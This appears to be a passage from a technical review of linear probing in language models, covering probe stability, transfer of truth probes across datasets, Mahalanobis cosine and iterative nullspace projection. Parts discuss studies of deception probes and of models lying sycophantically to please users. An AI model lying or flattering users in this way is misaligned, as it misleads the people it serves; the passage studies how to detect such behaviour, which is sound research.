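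A very strong penalty makes logistic regression return the mean-difference direction, so choosing the penalty partly means choosing between the two methods. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares their directions for two concepts. For compassion, the average cosine across layers was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, where the two classes overlapped more. The paper attributes the lower cosine to the logistic boundary rotating to separate overlapping classes better. That is reasonable, but a strong penalty would also produce high cosines. The same two methods gave almost perpendicular directions for the conflict probes of Balp-Straffon and colleagues, so agreement for one concept and procedure doesn't guarantee agreement for another.

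The penalty matters less as the sample grows if the loss is a sum over examples, as in the formula for logistic regression given earlier, because the sum grows while λ stays the same. With an average loss, a fixed λ keeps its influence however large the sample is. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, use an average. After choosing λ on validation data, they refit the probe on more examples and lower λ in proportion to compensate.

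Gao and colleagues also measured how the choice of penalty affects stability, using 18 combinations of model and dataset that covered concepts such as sentiment, sarcasm and hate speech. At every layer, they refitted the probe 20 times, each time after dropping a random 20% of the examples, and averaged the absolute cosines between all pairs of the resulting directions. They then averaged across layers. When they chose the penalty anew for each refit, the median across the 18 combinations was 0.90. With a fixed penalty, the median was 0.81, and the directions were less stable in 15 of the 18 combinations.

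The fixed penalty equals C = 1, the default in the widely used scikit-learn library, so many published probes probably use it. Across all the models and datasets Gao and colleagues tested, probes with this penalty were also 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the tuned probes, averaged over layers. They report that the tuned probes were also more stable than xRFM, a nonlinear method. That comparison is weaker because the xRFM directions were in standardized coordinates and the probe directions were in the original coordinates.

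### Weight vector against mean difference

In the same experiments, the mean difference was more stable on average across layers than either logistic probe, but 7.2 points less accurate than the tuned one. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) found a similar gap in stability in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B reason step by step on 25 tasks and saved the activation at every token of the reasoning. They then inserted each activation into a second run in which the model answered the same question directly. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't, and trained a linear probe to predict this label.

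Mehrafarin and Konstas divided each task's questions into five parts and trained the probe five times, leaving out a different part each time. With 25 tasks, three layers and two models, this gave 150 probes in five versions each. The solver ran until every coordinate of the gradient was below one millionth, so the starting weights can't explain any differences between versions. The versions differ in their training questions and possibly in the penalty, which they chose separately for each version.

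Across probes, the two least similar of the five versions had a median cosine of 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen for the weight vector, against 0.99 in both models for the mean difference. Performance hardly varied. At the paper's main layers, the AUROC averaged 0.84 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, with a median standard deviation of 0.011 across the five parts. Llama's probe for a typical task with 250 questions was trained on roughly 12,000 activations, about three per dimension. But activations from the same chain of reasoning are strongly correlated, so they carry less information than 12,000 independent ones would.

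The gap in stability follows from how sampling errors spread over the dimensions. If a coordinate has standard deviation s within each class, and n examples are split equally between the classes, the mean difference in that coordinate has a typical error of 2s/√n. The Fisher discriminant, if the coordinates are uncorrelated and their variances are known, divides the mean difference by s², so its error is 2/(s√n). Dimensions with little variance therefore have the smallest errors in the mean difference and the largest in the discriminant's weights. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, a thousand examples left an error of about 14 in the second logistic weight, while the best first weight was 3. The mean difference from the same examples would have an error of about 0.0006 in its second coordinate, compared with a first coordinate of 3.

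Activations vary little along many dimensions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports an effective dimensionality below 100 for its data, in a space of 8,192 dimensions. Mehrafarin and Konstas reduced the errors in probe weights along such dimensions by multiplying each weight vector by the covariance of the activations, which shrinks its components along them. The result, which they call the activation pattern, was as stable as the mean difference and almost identical to it, with a median cosine of 0.99.

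All these cosines overstate how reproducible a direction is, because the retrained versions share most of their examples. Any two of the five versions share three quarters of their questions, and any two of the refits by Gao and colleagues share about four fifths of their examples. If each example contributes an independent error to the direction, as it does in an average, only the unshared examples make two versions differ. To estimate the cosine between probes trained on separate samples, one then has to multiply the observed cosine's distance from 1 by four for the five versions and by about five for the refits.

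| Direction | Cosine with shared examples | Estimate for separate samples |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, tuned penalty (Gao and colleagues) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Weights, fixed penalty (Gao and colleagues) | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Weights, Llama (Mehrafarin and Konstas) | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| Weights, Qwen (Mehrafarin and Konstas) | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Mean difference, both models (Mehrafarin and Konstas) | 0.99 | 0.96 |

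These estimates are rough, partly because weights are not averages. The figures from Mehrafarin and Konstas also describe the least similar pair, so a typical pair would be more similar. Still, retrained probes can have a cosine of 0.8 with each other even if a second, independently collected dataset would give a very different direction.

Averaging also stabilizes directions that don't come from probes. *CircuitSteer* (2026) builds steering vectors for Gemma-2-2B by averaging over a circuit, a set of connected sparse-autoencoder features. When it drew two sets of examples from the same pool, the resulting circuits shared 58% to 77% of their connections, but the cosine between the steering vectors was 0.90 for toxicity and 0.97 for sycophancy.

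A stable direction isn't necessarily the best one for a study, as Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) found in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They used probes to measure how often a model's belief in one statement survives when the prompt adds another statement that the model doesn't reject. They then repeated the analysis with other types of probe. A support vector machine, which separates classes by a wide margin, largely reproduced the original results, but the mean difference was less consistent.

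Dies and colleagues suggest that this is because their measure needs well-calibrated probabilities for three classes (true, false and neither), and the mean difference is poorly suited to producing them. They also chose the layer separately for each type of probe. For example, for statements about cities in Llama-3.1-70B, they used layer 76 for the support vector machine and layer 36 for the mean difference. The agreement between the first two probes is therefore in the conclusions drawn from their scores, and doesn't show that their directions are similar.

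### What more data would settle

The most systematic evidence on sample size comes mainly from vision models. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) studied concept activation vectors, which are probe directions that separate images of a concept, such as "striped", from random images. They kept the concept images fixed and varied the number N of random images from 10 to 300. For each N, they trained 50 probes, each on different random images, and summed the variances of the weights. They repeated this for tabular data, text and image-text models, and for several kinds of linear classifier.

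The variance fell roughly in proportion to 1/N throughout. Starting weights, optimizer and penalty mainly changed how large the variance was at a given N, rather than how fast it fell. This suggests that sampling, not the optimizer's seed, is the main source of variation in these probes. The mean difference had the lowest variance for a given amount of computing time.

A stronger penalty can lower the total variance of the weights just by making them smaller, so comparing directions requires converting the variance to a cosine. If V is the total variance and ℓ is the length of the vector that the weights approach as N grows, two independent probes have a cosine of about ℓ²/(ℓ² + V). Suppose this is 0.5 with 30 random images. Using 300 images reduces V to a tenth and raises the cosine to 0.91, and using 3,000 raises it to 0.99.

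Wenkmann and Garreau prove the 1/N rate for penalized logistic regression, but they assume that the weights approach a fixed vector. That vector also depends on the particular concept images, and a typical concept in the dataset they use has about 50. Adding more random images doesn't reduce the error from having so few concept images.

A conclusion based on a probe direction may remain unstable even when the direction settles. Researchers often use concept activation vectors to compute the share of images in a class, say zebras, for which a small step along the direction would raise the network's score for that class. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of this share often stopped falling as N grew. For some images the effect of the step is close to zero, so a tiny change in the direction can flip its sign. They recommend averaging the share over several probes.

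Gao and colleagues also offer a theory of what happens when the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. Their model has a true direction v, and a trained weight vector consists of a component of length α along v and a random remainder of length σ perpendicular to it. If the remainders of two probes from separate samples are also perpendicular to each other, the cosine between the probes is

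α² / (α² + σ²)

Accuracy in this model depends only on the ratio α/σ, so the penalty that gives the best accuracy also gives the most stable direction. This holds because the model assumes the same variance in every dimension, which rules out a flat optimum. In real activations, the mean difference was more stable than the tuned probe but less accurate, so the most stable direction is not always the most accurate.

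In simulations too, unequal variances can change a probe's direction without changing its accuracy. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) trains linear classifiers on synthetic data with one informative axis and noise in every other dimension, using a penalty on the scores instead of the weights. With more examples than dimensions, doubling the noise left accuracy unchanged but altered the cosine between the classifier's weights and the informative axis. Doubling the noise rescales those coordinates, so the best classifier halves their weights and its scores stay the same. If the noise weights had a combined norm equal to the informative weight, halving them would raise the cosine from 0.71 to 0.89.

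More data would therefore remove the differences between repeated runs of one procedure, though very slowly if there are low-variance dimensions, but not the differences between procedures. Mehrafarin and Konstas found a median cosine of 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen between the weight vector and the activation pattern, which is nearly the same as the mean difference. Some of this gap is sampling noise in the weights. A probe's cosine with the direction it would reach given unlimited data is the square root of its cosine with a probe trained on an independent sample. Correcting for noise this way, with the estimates for separate samples, gives cosines of about 0.57 and 0.38, or angles of roughly 55° and 67°.

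## How much does the direction depend on which examples define the concept?

A probe direction eventually stops changing as more examples of the same kind are added, but the final direction depends on everything that distinguishes the positive from the negative examples in that dataset. If the true sentences are also longer than the false ones, the probe puts some of its weight on length. Truth probes trained on different datasets often have low cosine similarities, and researchers disagree about whether this means that language models represent several notions of truth.

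### How a correlated feature enters the weights

Suppose one coordinate of the activations encodes whether a sentence is true, with class means 2 apart, and another encodes sentence length, with class means 1 apart because true sentences are longer. Within each class, the two coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1. The mean difference and the Fisher discriminant then both point along (2, 1), which is 27° from the truth axis. Including length improves classification, raising the AUROC from 0.921 to 0.943. In a second dataset, where true sentences are shorter by the same amount, the best probe is (2, −1). The two probes have a cosine similarity of 0.6, although both give the truth coordinate the same weight.

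Several such features can almost completely hide a concept that two datasets share. If there are ten, all as strong as length and each pointing a random way in each dataset, the cosine between the two probes averages 4/14, or 0.29. Each probe has an AUROC of 0.996 on its own dataset and typically about 0.78 on the other.

In this example the extra features improve accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can use such features even when they don't improve accuracy. They assume that the activation divides cleanly into coordinates that respond to the concept and coordinates that don't, and that the concept coordinates alone classify every training example correctly. The probe has no offset and maximizes the margin, as logistic regression does when its penalty approaches zero. Among probes that use only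 the concept coordinates, one has the widest margin. If the other coordinates can also correctly classify the few examples closest to that probe's hyperplane, a probe trained on all the coordinates will give the other coordinates some weight.

If we rotate the clean probe by a small angle θ towards the other coordinates, the concept coordinates' contribution to the margin of the closest examples shrinks by a fraction of about θ²/2, while the other coordinates add an amount proportional to θ. The gain is larger than the loss when θ is small enough. Examples further from the hyperplane may lose some margin, but not enough to become the closest. The rotated probe therefore has a wider margin than the clean one.

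Suppose the first coordinate carries the concept, the positive examples are at (1, 0.75) and (3, −1), and the negative examples are at (−1, −0.75) and (−3, 1). The direction (1, 0) classifies all four correctly with a margin of 1. The direction (4, 3), which is 37° away, has the widest possible margin, 1.25. But the second coordinate matches the sign of the label in only half of the examples, and its average is slightly lower in the positive class. The mean difference, (4, −0.25), so gives that coordinate a small negative weight, while the widest-margin probe gives it a large positive one.

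The condition on the closest examples is easy to meet in thousands of dimensions. By Cover's result, a few hundred points in general position are linearly separable under any labelling, so the other coordinates can nearly always separate the closest examples, even if those coordinates are unrelated to the concept. Real activations don't divide cleanly into two sets of coordinates, so Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments without assuming this division.

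Kumar and colleagues used four datasets, each with one label for a main task and another for a concept that might be correlated with it. In MultiNLI, the main task is to tell whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept is the presence of negation words such as "never". One set of tweets pairs mentions of other users with the author's gender, another pairs sentiment with the author's race, and a synthetic set pairs number words with sentence length. The researchers varied how often the two labels agreed, starting from 50%, which means no correlation.

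They trained a main-task classifier that didn't use the concept, by training it only on examples with the same concept label. Then they trained a probe for the concept, deleted every activation's component along the probe direction, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this many times. If the probes had found only the concept, the deletions wouldn't have affected the main-task classifier. On MultiNLI, its accuracy fell to chance whenever the main-task and concept labels were correlated, and on both sets of tweets it dropped below 60%. In the synthetic data, accuracy fell to chance even without a correlation, so repeated deletion can destroy unrelated information, but it fell faster when the correlation was stronger.

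Deletion also made the synthetic classifier depend on sentence length, which it had previously ignored. When the labels agreed on 80% of examples, changing a sentence's length changed the predicted probability by about 25% by the time the classifier's accuracy started to fall. A probe direction that mixes the two features would explain this, because deleting a mixture from the activations leaves the classifier's input partly dependent on both.

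### Truth probes from different datasets

Early results suggested that some truth probes generalise well to new datasets. *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a 2024 online post, compared about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat across eight training methods, ten layers and 18 datasets, with 400 training questions per probe. It measured "recovered accuracy", which is a probe's accuracy on a new dataset divided by that of the best probe trained on that dataset. In the middle and late layers, 36% of probes recovered more than 80%. The best probe, a mean difference from a dataset about classifying encyclopaedia entries by topic, recovered 92.8% on average.

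This measure makes weak probes look better than they are. If the best direct probe on a two-choice dataset is right 60% of the time, a coin toss, which is right 50% of the time, recovers 83% of that accuracy. When a reader asked about this, the author replied that the reference accuracies had looked sensible. The comparison also found that the Fisher discriminant did better than the mean difference on the dataset it was trained on but worse on others. One would expect this of a method that makes fuller use of correlates particular to a dataset, although estimating a covariance matrix from 400 examples would also hurt its accuracy.

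Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached a much more negative conclusion. They had Qwen-2.5-7B answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics, and used another language model to judge the answers. They then trained logistic probes to predict whether an answer was correct. Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5. The exception was the pair trained on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two sets of general-knowledge questions. Their cosine was above 0.7, and each probe worked well on the other's dataset. For most other pairs of tasks, AUROC fell substantially when a probe trained on one task was tested on the other.

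The word "orthogonal" is too strong for these cosines. The activations have 3,584 dimensions, where two random directions have a typical cosine of 0.017, so probes with a cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 would be much more similar than random directions. Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which use only some of the coordinates, and found that most pairs shared less than 15% of the coordinates they used. But a sparsity penalty tends to keep one of several near-identical coordinates and drop the rest, so small differences in the data can change which coordinates it keeps.

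Their transfer experiments are more convincing. A probe trained on six tasks did poorly on the seventh, and so did the best weighted sum of the six separate probes. They also found that a plain sum of all seven probes did about as well as one probe trained on all seven datasets. They argue from this that the directions don't overlap, since overlapping directions would interfere with each other in the sum. That doesn't follow, because adding probes that share a component strengthens that component.

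Azizian and colleagues probed for whether the model's own answer was right. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed for whether a statement the model reads is true, which let them control the statements closely. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probe had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning that it ranked almost every false sentence above every true one.

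Poulis and colleagues conclude that early-layer probes mainly capture polarity (whether a sentence contains a negation), but polarity alone can't be the explanation, because all the training sentences were affirmative. A feature for whether the city and country in a sentence belong together would fit better, since it coincides with truth in affirmative sentences and is the opposite of truth in negated ones. In the middle layers the probe transferred well to negated sentences, so the model seems to combine this feature with the negation by then. The same training set produces a probe for a correlate of truth in the early layers and one that behaves much more like a truth probe later on.

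Transfer to harder tasks was uneven. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country had an AUROC of 0.57 on the same kind of statement about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82. At layer 25, however, a probe trained on one-step arithmetic ("37 + 15 = 52") averaged 0.96 on simple statements about cities.

The direction also depended on the prompt, even with the same statements and labels. Poulis and colleagues trained one probe on bare statements and another on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?". For the simple factual tasks, the two directions were almost perpendicular. Probes trained with differently worded questions were closely aligned with each other, so a small sample is unlikely to be the main reason the first two directions differed.

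Deception probes show even larger failures. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on several deception datasets and tested each on the others, with AUROCs from 0.147 to 0.874. Retraining each probe at the layer that suited the target dataset made the average slightly worse. The paper concludes that different types of deception occupy disjoint regions of the activation space, but this can't fully explain the results far below 0.5. A probe that has nothing in common with the new dataset should score about 0.5, so a score of 0.147 means that the probe picked up a feature that also distinguishes the new classes, but with the opposite sign.

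### Why ordinary cosine misleads

Cosine is a poor guide to transfer, although low cosines and low transfer often appear together in these studies. Among the probes of Azizian and colleagues, cosine explained only 35% of the variation in how much AUROC a probe lost on a new task. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, which found a much better measure, tested logistic probes in Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and several kinds of lying. The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs, even for definitional and empirical truth, although the definitional probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements. The cosine was also near zero for sycophancy and definitional truth, where the AUROC was 0.60.

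The Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights dimensions by how much the activations vary along them, distinguished the two cases. Across all pairs of datasets, a linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. These activations vary little along most dimensions, and a probe's weights on those dimensions change its direction but hardly affect its scores, as in the earlier two-coordinate example.

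Ordinary cosine can also overstate how similar two probes are. The directions (1, 0) and (0.95, 0.31) have a cosine of 0.95. But if the second coordinate of the activations is uncorrelated with the first and has ten times its standard deviation, the two probes' scores correlate at only 0.29. This correlation depends on the data, so two probes may be interchangeable on one dataset and quite different on another.

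In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) extended the comparison to two smaller models, other layers and 24 datasets, including some unrelated to truth. They always used the covariance of the probe's test data.

| Task and model | R², Mahalanobis cosine | R², ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Truthfulness, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.935 | 0.530 |
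| Truthfulness, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.994 | 0.656 |
| Gender classification, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| General language tasks, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.936 | 0.057 |

They also show mathematically why the relation is nearly linear when the classes are equal in size and the scores are Gaussian. With the within-class covariance, the Mahalanobis cosine is proportional to d′, as derived earlier, while AUROC is an S-shaped function of d′. With the total covariance, which includes the distance between the classes, the cosine levels off as d′ grows, in nearly the same way as AUROC. A probe that separates the new classes by one standard deviation then has a Mahalanobis cosine of about 0.45 and an AUROC of 0.76, and one that separates them by two has values of 0.71 and 0.92.

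The proof also shows when a straight line should fit less well. Using the within-class covariance lowered R² on the main truthfulness data from 0.98 to 0.83, and using a mean difference as the reference direction lowered it to 0.79. In simulations, very unequal class sizes lowered it to 0.84. When even the best probe separated the classes poorly, each task had its own slope, and a single line fitted to all tasks had an R² of 0.67.

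The high R² reveals less about truth than it may appear to. As Ying and colleagues acknowledge, the Mahalanobis cosine requires labelled data from the new task, which is used to train a reference probe. Anyone who has that data can test the old probe on it directly. The measure is mainly useful for explaining why probes with near-zero ordinary cosines can still transfer extremely well. It can't show why two probes agree, since two probes that rely on the same correlate of truth would also have a high Mahalanobis cosine.

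### One concept or several?

If the Mahalanobis cosine or a transfer test shows that probes differ in more than low-variance dimensions, the difference has two main explanations. The model may represent several concepts that people give the same label, such as factual truth and sincerity. Or it may represent one concept, which each dataset mixes with different correlates, as in the example with ten features.

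*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) considers whether the low cosines between hallucination probes come from different types of hallucination or from artefacts such as prompt templates. It finds that mean differences from the same dataset largely agree, while those from different datasets are nearly perpendicular. This makes sampling noise an unlikely cause, but it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because the examples in a single dataset usually share both the type of hallucination and the template.

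A better experiment would vary subject and format independently. One could write true and false claims about two subjects, such as geography and arithmetic, both as plain statements and as questions with answers. In all four sets, length, negation and the familiarity of the words would have to be unrelated to the label. One would then train a probe on each set and test it on the other three. If the probes transfer across subjects but not formats, the format is the problem. If they transfer across formats but not subjects, it becomes more likely that the model represents truth separately for the two subjects.

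Existing studies cover parts of this design. Poulis and colleagues changed only the prompt format, and the direction turned by almost 90°. They didn't report Mahalanobis cosines, but transfer also suffered. At some layers, probes trained on bare statements did much worse on simple factual statements that followed the question. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* did nearly the reverse, using definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements that all followed the same request, "Please tell me a fact". Probes transferred well among these types, which favours a shared signal, although the shared format may have helped them transfer.

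A shared format can even produce perfect transfer. In *Rift* (2026), probes for lies about one subject, such as geography, had an AUROC of 1.000 on lies about others, but the paper warns that they may have learned the template shared by all the lies. A classifier trained only on the text can test for some of these shortcuts. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) ran this test on a result from Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), in which probes trained on affirmative and negated sentences about cities were used to classify negated sentences about Spanish–English translations. The text classifier was right 50% of the time, compared with 96% and 99% for probes on two Llama-2 models, so simple cues in the wording can't explain this transfer.

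A probe trained on all domains together is weaker evidence for a general truth direction than it seems. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, ordinary truth probes had an AUROC of about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, in which the model abandons its own answer for the one the user prefers. A probe trained on every domain did well on all of them, which the paper takes as proof that a general truth direction exists. A direction that classifies all the domains does exist, but if two domains relied on entirely separate features, the sum of their two probes could classify both. The paper acknowledges that its general direction may be such a sum. Leaving one domain out of training would be a stronger test. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks, it failed on the seventh.

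According to the paper, general and specific directions coexist. After the directions that worked across domains were removed, new probes still classified their own domain well but were near chance on the others. The remaining directions could represent a kind of truth specific to one domain, or they could be artefacts of one dataset. A language model wrote most of the statements, which the paper says may have introduced spurious features.

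Artefacts in the text are less likely to explain the result on sycophancy. In the base versions of Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, before they were trained as chat assistants, probes trained on the other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying. In the chat versions, this fell to 0.62 and 0.59. Chat training must therefore have changed how the model represents either sycophancy or something correlated with it.

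Testing a probe on examples where the candidate concepts disagree is the most direct way to find out which one it tracks. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* includes a dataset in which the model is told to pretend to be dishonest. A true statement then violates the request, so it is labeled a lie. On these labels, a probe for literal truth should have an AUROC near 0, and a probe for complying with the user's expectation should have one near 1. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had an AUROC of about 0.55, so neither concept alone explains the result. A probe trained on this dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it partly tracked literal truth with the sign reversed. Both results suggest that these probes combine literal truth with something else that coincides with it in one dataset and opposes it in the other.

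## Why can a concept still be decoded after a probe direction is removed?

Deleting a probe direction from the activations usually leaves most of the difference between the two classes in place, so a new probe trained on the edited activations can be almost as accurate as the first. But if a concept has only two classes, a single deletion along the difference between the class means prevents logistic regression and similar methods from decoding it. Some researchers have found a new perpendicular probe after each of dozens of deletions and concluded that the concept occupies many directions, but the number of rounds depends mostly on how well each deleted direction is chosen.

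### Train, delete, repeat

The standard procedure is iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed to remove attributes such as gender from representations of text. It starts with an ordinary linear classifier for the attribute. If w is the classifier's direction, scaled to length one, the procedure replaces every vector x with

x′ = x − (w·x)w

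Now w·x′ = 0 for every example, which means that every x′ lies in the nullspace of w and the classifier gives all examples the same score. The procedure then trains a second classifier on the edited vectors. Its direction is perpendicular to w, because a weight along w no longer affects any score and the penalty removes it. The procedure deletes this direction too, trains a third classifier, and continues until no new classifier does better than guessing from the class proportions. Ravfogel and colleagues call this state linear guarding.

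They tested the procedure on GloVe, which represents each word as a vector. From the 150,000 most common words, they took the 7,500 with the largest component along "he" minus "she" as male-biased and the 7,500 at the other end as female-biased, and added 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier initially told the two gendered groups apart with 100% accuracy, but after 35 rounds this fell to 49.3%, no better than guessing. A small neural network still reached 85.0% on the edited vectors, although another nonlinear classifier, a support vector machine with a radial kernel, was at chance.

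After ten rounds, linear accuracy had already fallen to 54.4%. Deleting ten hand-chosen directions, such as "woman" minus "man", left it at 80.7%. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that the vectors encode gender in many subtle ways, and that "dozens to hundreds" of perpendicular directions span the gender subspace.

Their labels make this conclusion doubtful. A word counted as male-biased because of its component along "he" minus "she", so that direction alone separates the two groups perfectly. It was also one of the ten hand-picked directions, yet accuracy was still 80.7% after all ten were deleted. This can happen because other coordinates of the word vectors correlate with the deleted component, and a new classifier can use them.

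### Twenty perpendicular truth probes

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, applied the same idea to contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains truth probes without labels. Over 20 rounds, he trained one CCS probe at a time, each constrained to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. He used UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 1,024-dimensional activations, and GPT-J, which has 4,096-dimensional activations and was trained only to predict the next token. For each model, he kept only datasets on which a probe trained with labels was at least 90% accurate.

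When Roger trained the probes on all datasets together, average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds. The drop was especially small on UnifiedQA, where the first deletion lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. He concludes that there are at least 20 perpendicular candidates for the direction that represents the model's beliefs, and that combinations of them are often good candidates too. Picking the right candidate would then take at least 20 bits of information, since each of the 20 directions could be in the combination or not.

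Roger also tested probes with random weights and no training. CCS doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true", so the usual evaluation swaps all the answers if accuracy is below 50%. With this swap, random probes averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets. He therefore recommends comparing CCS with random probes instead of with 50% accuracy.

A random probe can be this accurate without there being many truth features. Let tr S be the total within-class variance, summed over all dimensions. A random direction r of length one picks up about ‖Δμ‖/√d of the mean difference Δμ, and if the variance is spread over many dimensions, its scores have a standard deviation of about √(tr S/d). The dimension d cancels when we divide one by the other. For Gaussian classes of equal size and a threshold midway between them, the average accuracy after the swap is

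1/2 + arctan(R/2)/π, where R = ‖Δμ‖/√(tr S)

This equals 75% when R = 2, meaning the class means are twice as far apart as the typical distance between an example and its class mean. A random direction in 1,024 dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of only 0.03 with the mean difference, but that is enough to reach 75% when the classes are this far apart.

Roger then ran CCS with ten seeds on single datasets and compared the directions. He reports that CCS always found roughly the same direction on the datasets where it was accurate, and he considers even a cosine of 0.4 large in a space of this size. That cosine is about 13 times the chance level in UnifiedQA, but it corresponds to an angle of 66°, so "roughly the same" overstates the similarity.

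Collin Burns, one of the inventors of CCS, replied that he had never claimed to find a uniquely good direction. He was interested in how many functionally different directions there were, and he would call all 20 probes equivalent if they sorted statements into the same two groups. His best guess was that the activations form two well-separated clusters, in which case he would expect many different hyperplanes to separate them.

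Accuracy alone doesn't show how often two probes agree. They disagree only where exactly one of them is wrong, so if one is right 92% of the time and the other 91%, they could agree on anywhere from 83% to 99% of the examples. Comparing their answers on each example would show the actual figure.

A reader suggested another test in the discussion, which was to add up the 20 probes' scores. If every probe had an accuracy of 92% and their errors were independent, the sum would separate the classes √20 times as well as one probe and would almost never be wrong. If they all made the same errors, the sum would still be right 92% of the time. Roger didn't run the experiment, but he expected little improvement, because a sum of linear probes is itself a linear probe and logistic regression would have found it if it were much better. If he is right, the 20 probes share most of their information, which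 supports Burns.

### How much does one deletion remove?

Suppose a probe direction w has a cosine similarity of c with the mean difference Δμ. Deleting w from all activations changes both class means, and the difference between them becomes

Δμ′ = Δμ − (w·Δμ)w

The deleted part has length c‖Δμ‖ and is perpendicular to the rest, so by Pythagoras' theorem the remaining difference has length

‖Δμ′‖ = √(1 − c²) ‖Δμ‖

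Removing a probe direction that has a cosine of 0.1 with the mean difference leaves 99.5% of the mean difference. A cosine of 0.5 leaves 87%, and even a cosine of 0.98 leaves 20%. Accurate probes often have low cosines with the mean difference. For example, the reasoning probes of Mehrafarin and Konstas had median cosines of 0.30 and 0.23 with a direction nearly identical to the mean difference. Removing a probe direction with one of these cosines would leave about 95% or 97% of the mean difference, respectively.

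The remaining difference can be just as useful for classification. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01 and a mean difference of (3, 0), the probe (1, 10) was almost perpendicular to the mean difference but had an AUROC of 0.9826. If we delete this direction, the only one left is (10, −1), which has an AUROC of 0.9831, the same as the best probe had before the deletion.

This example also shows that perpendicular probes can carry the same information. The directions (1, 10) and (10, −1) are perpendicular, but their scores correlate at 0.995 within each class because both depend almost entirely on the first coordinate. When Roger describes perpendicular probes as "using completely different information", he assumes that perpendicular directions have unrelated scores, which is true only if the activations vary equally in all directions.

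We can also work out what 20 deletions do. If the directions w₁, …, w₂₀ are mutually perpendicular, each removes its own part of the mean difference, and the remaining length is

‖Δμ‖ √(1 − c₁² − c₂² − … − c₂₀²)

where cᵢ is the cosine of wᵢ with the original mean difference. The squared cosines can't add up to more than 1, so their average is at most 0.05 and a typical cosine is at most about 0.22. At least some of the 20 probes must therefore be far from the mean difference, however accurate they are. If every cosine were 0.1, the 20 deletions together would still leave 89% of the mean difference.

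The number of rounds needed depends on these angles. If each new probe had a cosine of 0.1 with what remained of the mean difference, shrinking the difference to 1% of its original size would take about 900 rounds. With the GloVe vectors, it shrank to a tenth in only 14 rounds. This takes a cosine of about 0.5 in every round, which is plausible with thousands of labelled words and only 300 dimensions. With a few hundred examples in 4,096 dimensions, the probes would probably align much less closely with the mean difference and the procedure would probably need many more rounds, even if the model represented the concept in the same way.

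### Deleting the mean difference instead

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, repeated the GloVe experiments but removed only one direction, the difference between the class means. They call this mean projection. It lowered a linear classifier's accuracy on male-biased and female-biased words to 50.6%, while iterative projection took 14 rounds to reach 50.5%. With neutral words as a third class, removing two mean differences lowered accuracy to 34.2%, while iterative projection took 12 rounds to reach 34.9%.

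A support vector machine gives a poor direction to remove because only the examples closest to the boundary determine it. Two datasets that share those examples get the same direction, even if most of their other examples lie in quite different places. Removing that direction guarantees only that any new hyperplane will misclassify at least one example.

Some of the extra rounds' other effects looked like improvements. After 35 rounds, the correlation between word-vector similarity and human judgements on SimLex-999, a standard set of word pairs, had risen from 0.373 to 0.489. Associations between gendered names and stereotypical words had also weakened. One possible interpretation is that the later rounds removed subtler traces of gender.

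To test this, Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed the mean projection with 34 deletions in random directions, and repeated this 500 times. The SimLex correlation averaged 0.478, and 0.489 was within the range of the random runs. Without the mean projection, 35 random deletions still raised it to 0.447. The results for stereotypes were similar but less uniform. Mean projection plus random deletions matched the iterative method on one of three tests and was slightly worse on another. On the third, it ended near zero, while the iterative method overshot into the opposite bias. Random deletions alone didn't reduce the stereotypes, so the first step has to target gender, but most of the later rounds seem to have acted like random deletions.

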